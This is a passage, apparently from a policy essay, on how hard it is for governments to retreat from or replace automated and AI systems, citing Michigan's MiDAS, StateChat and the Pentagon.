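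Human staff were also available to take over. MiDAS had decided fraud cases for less than two years when Michigan returned the decisions to people, many of whom must have remembered how to make them. An office that had automated the same work for fifteen years might have few such people left. Contractors already helped build 72 percent of the federal AI uses that agencies have fully deployed and described.

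General-purpose models may affect whether governments retreat from a system or replace it more than anything else does. MiDAS was built for one agency's work, and Michigan was still preparing to replace it eight years after its automatic decisions had caused a scandal. The State Department changed the model behind StateChat within weeks. When a substitute is that easy to find, a dissatisfied minister has less reason to return the work to staff. Distrust might then lead governments to change suppliers often while delegating more and more. The Pentagon's seven months suggest that both replacement and retreat get harder as a model becomes part of other systems.
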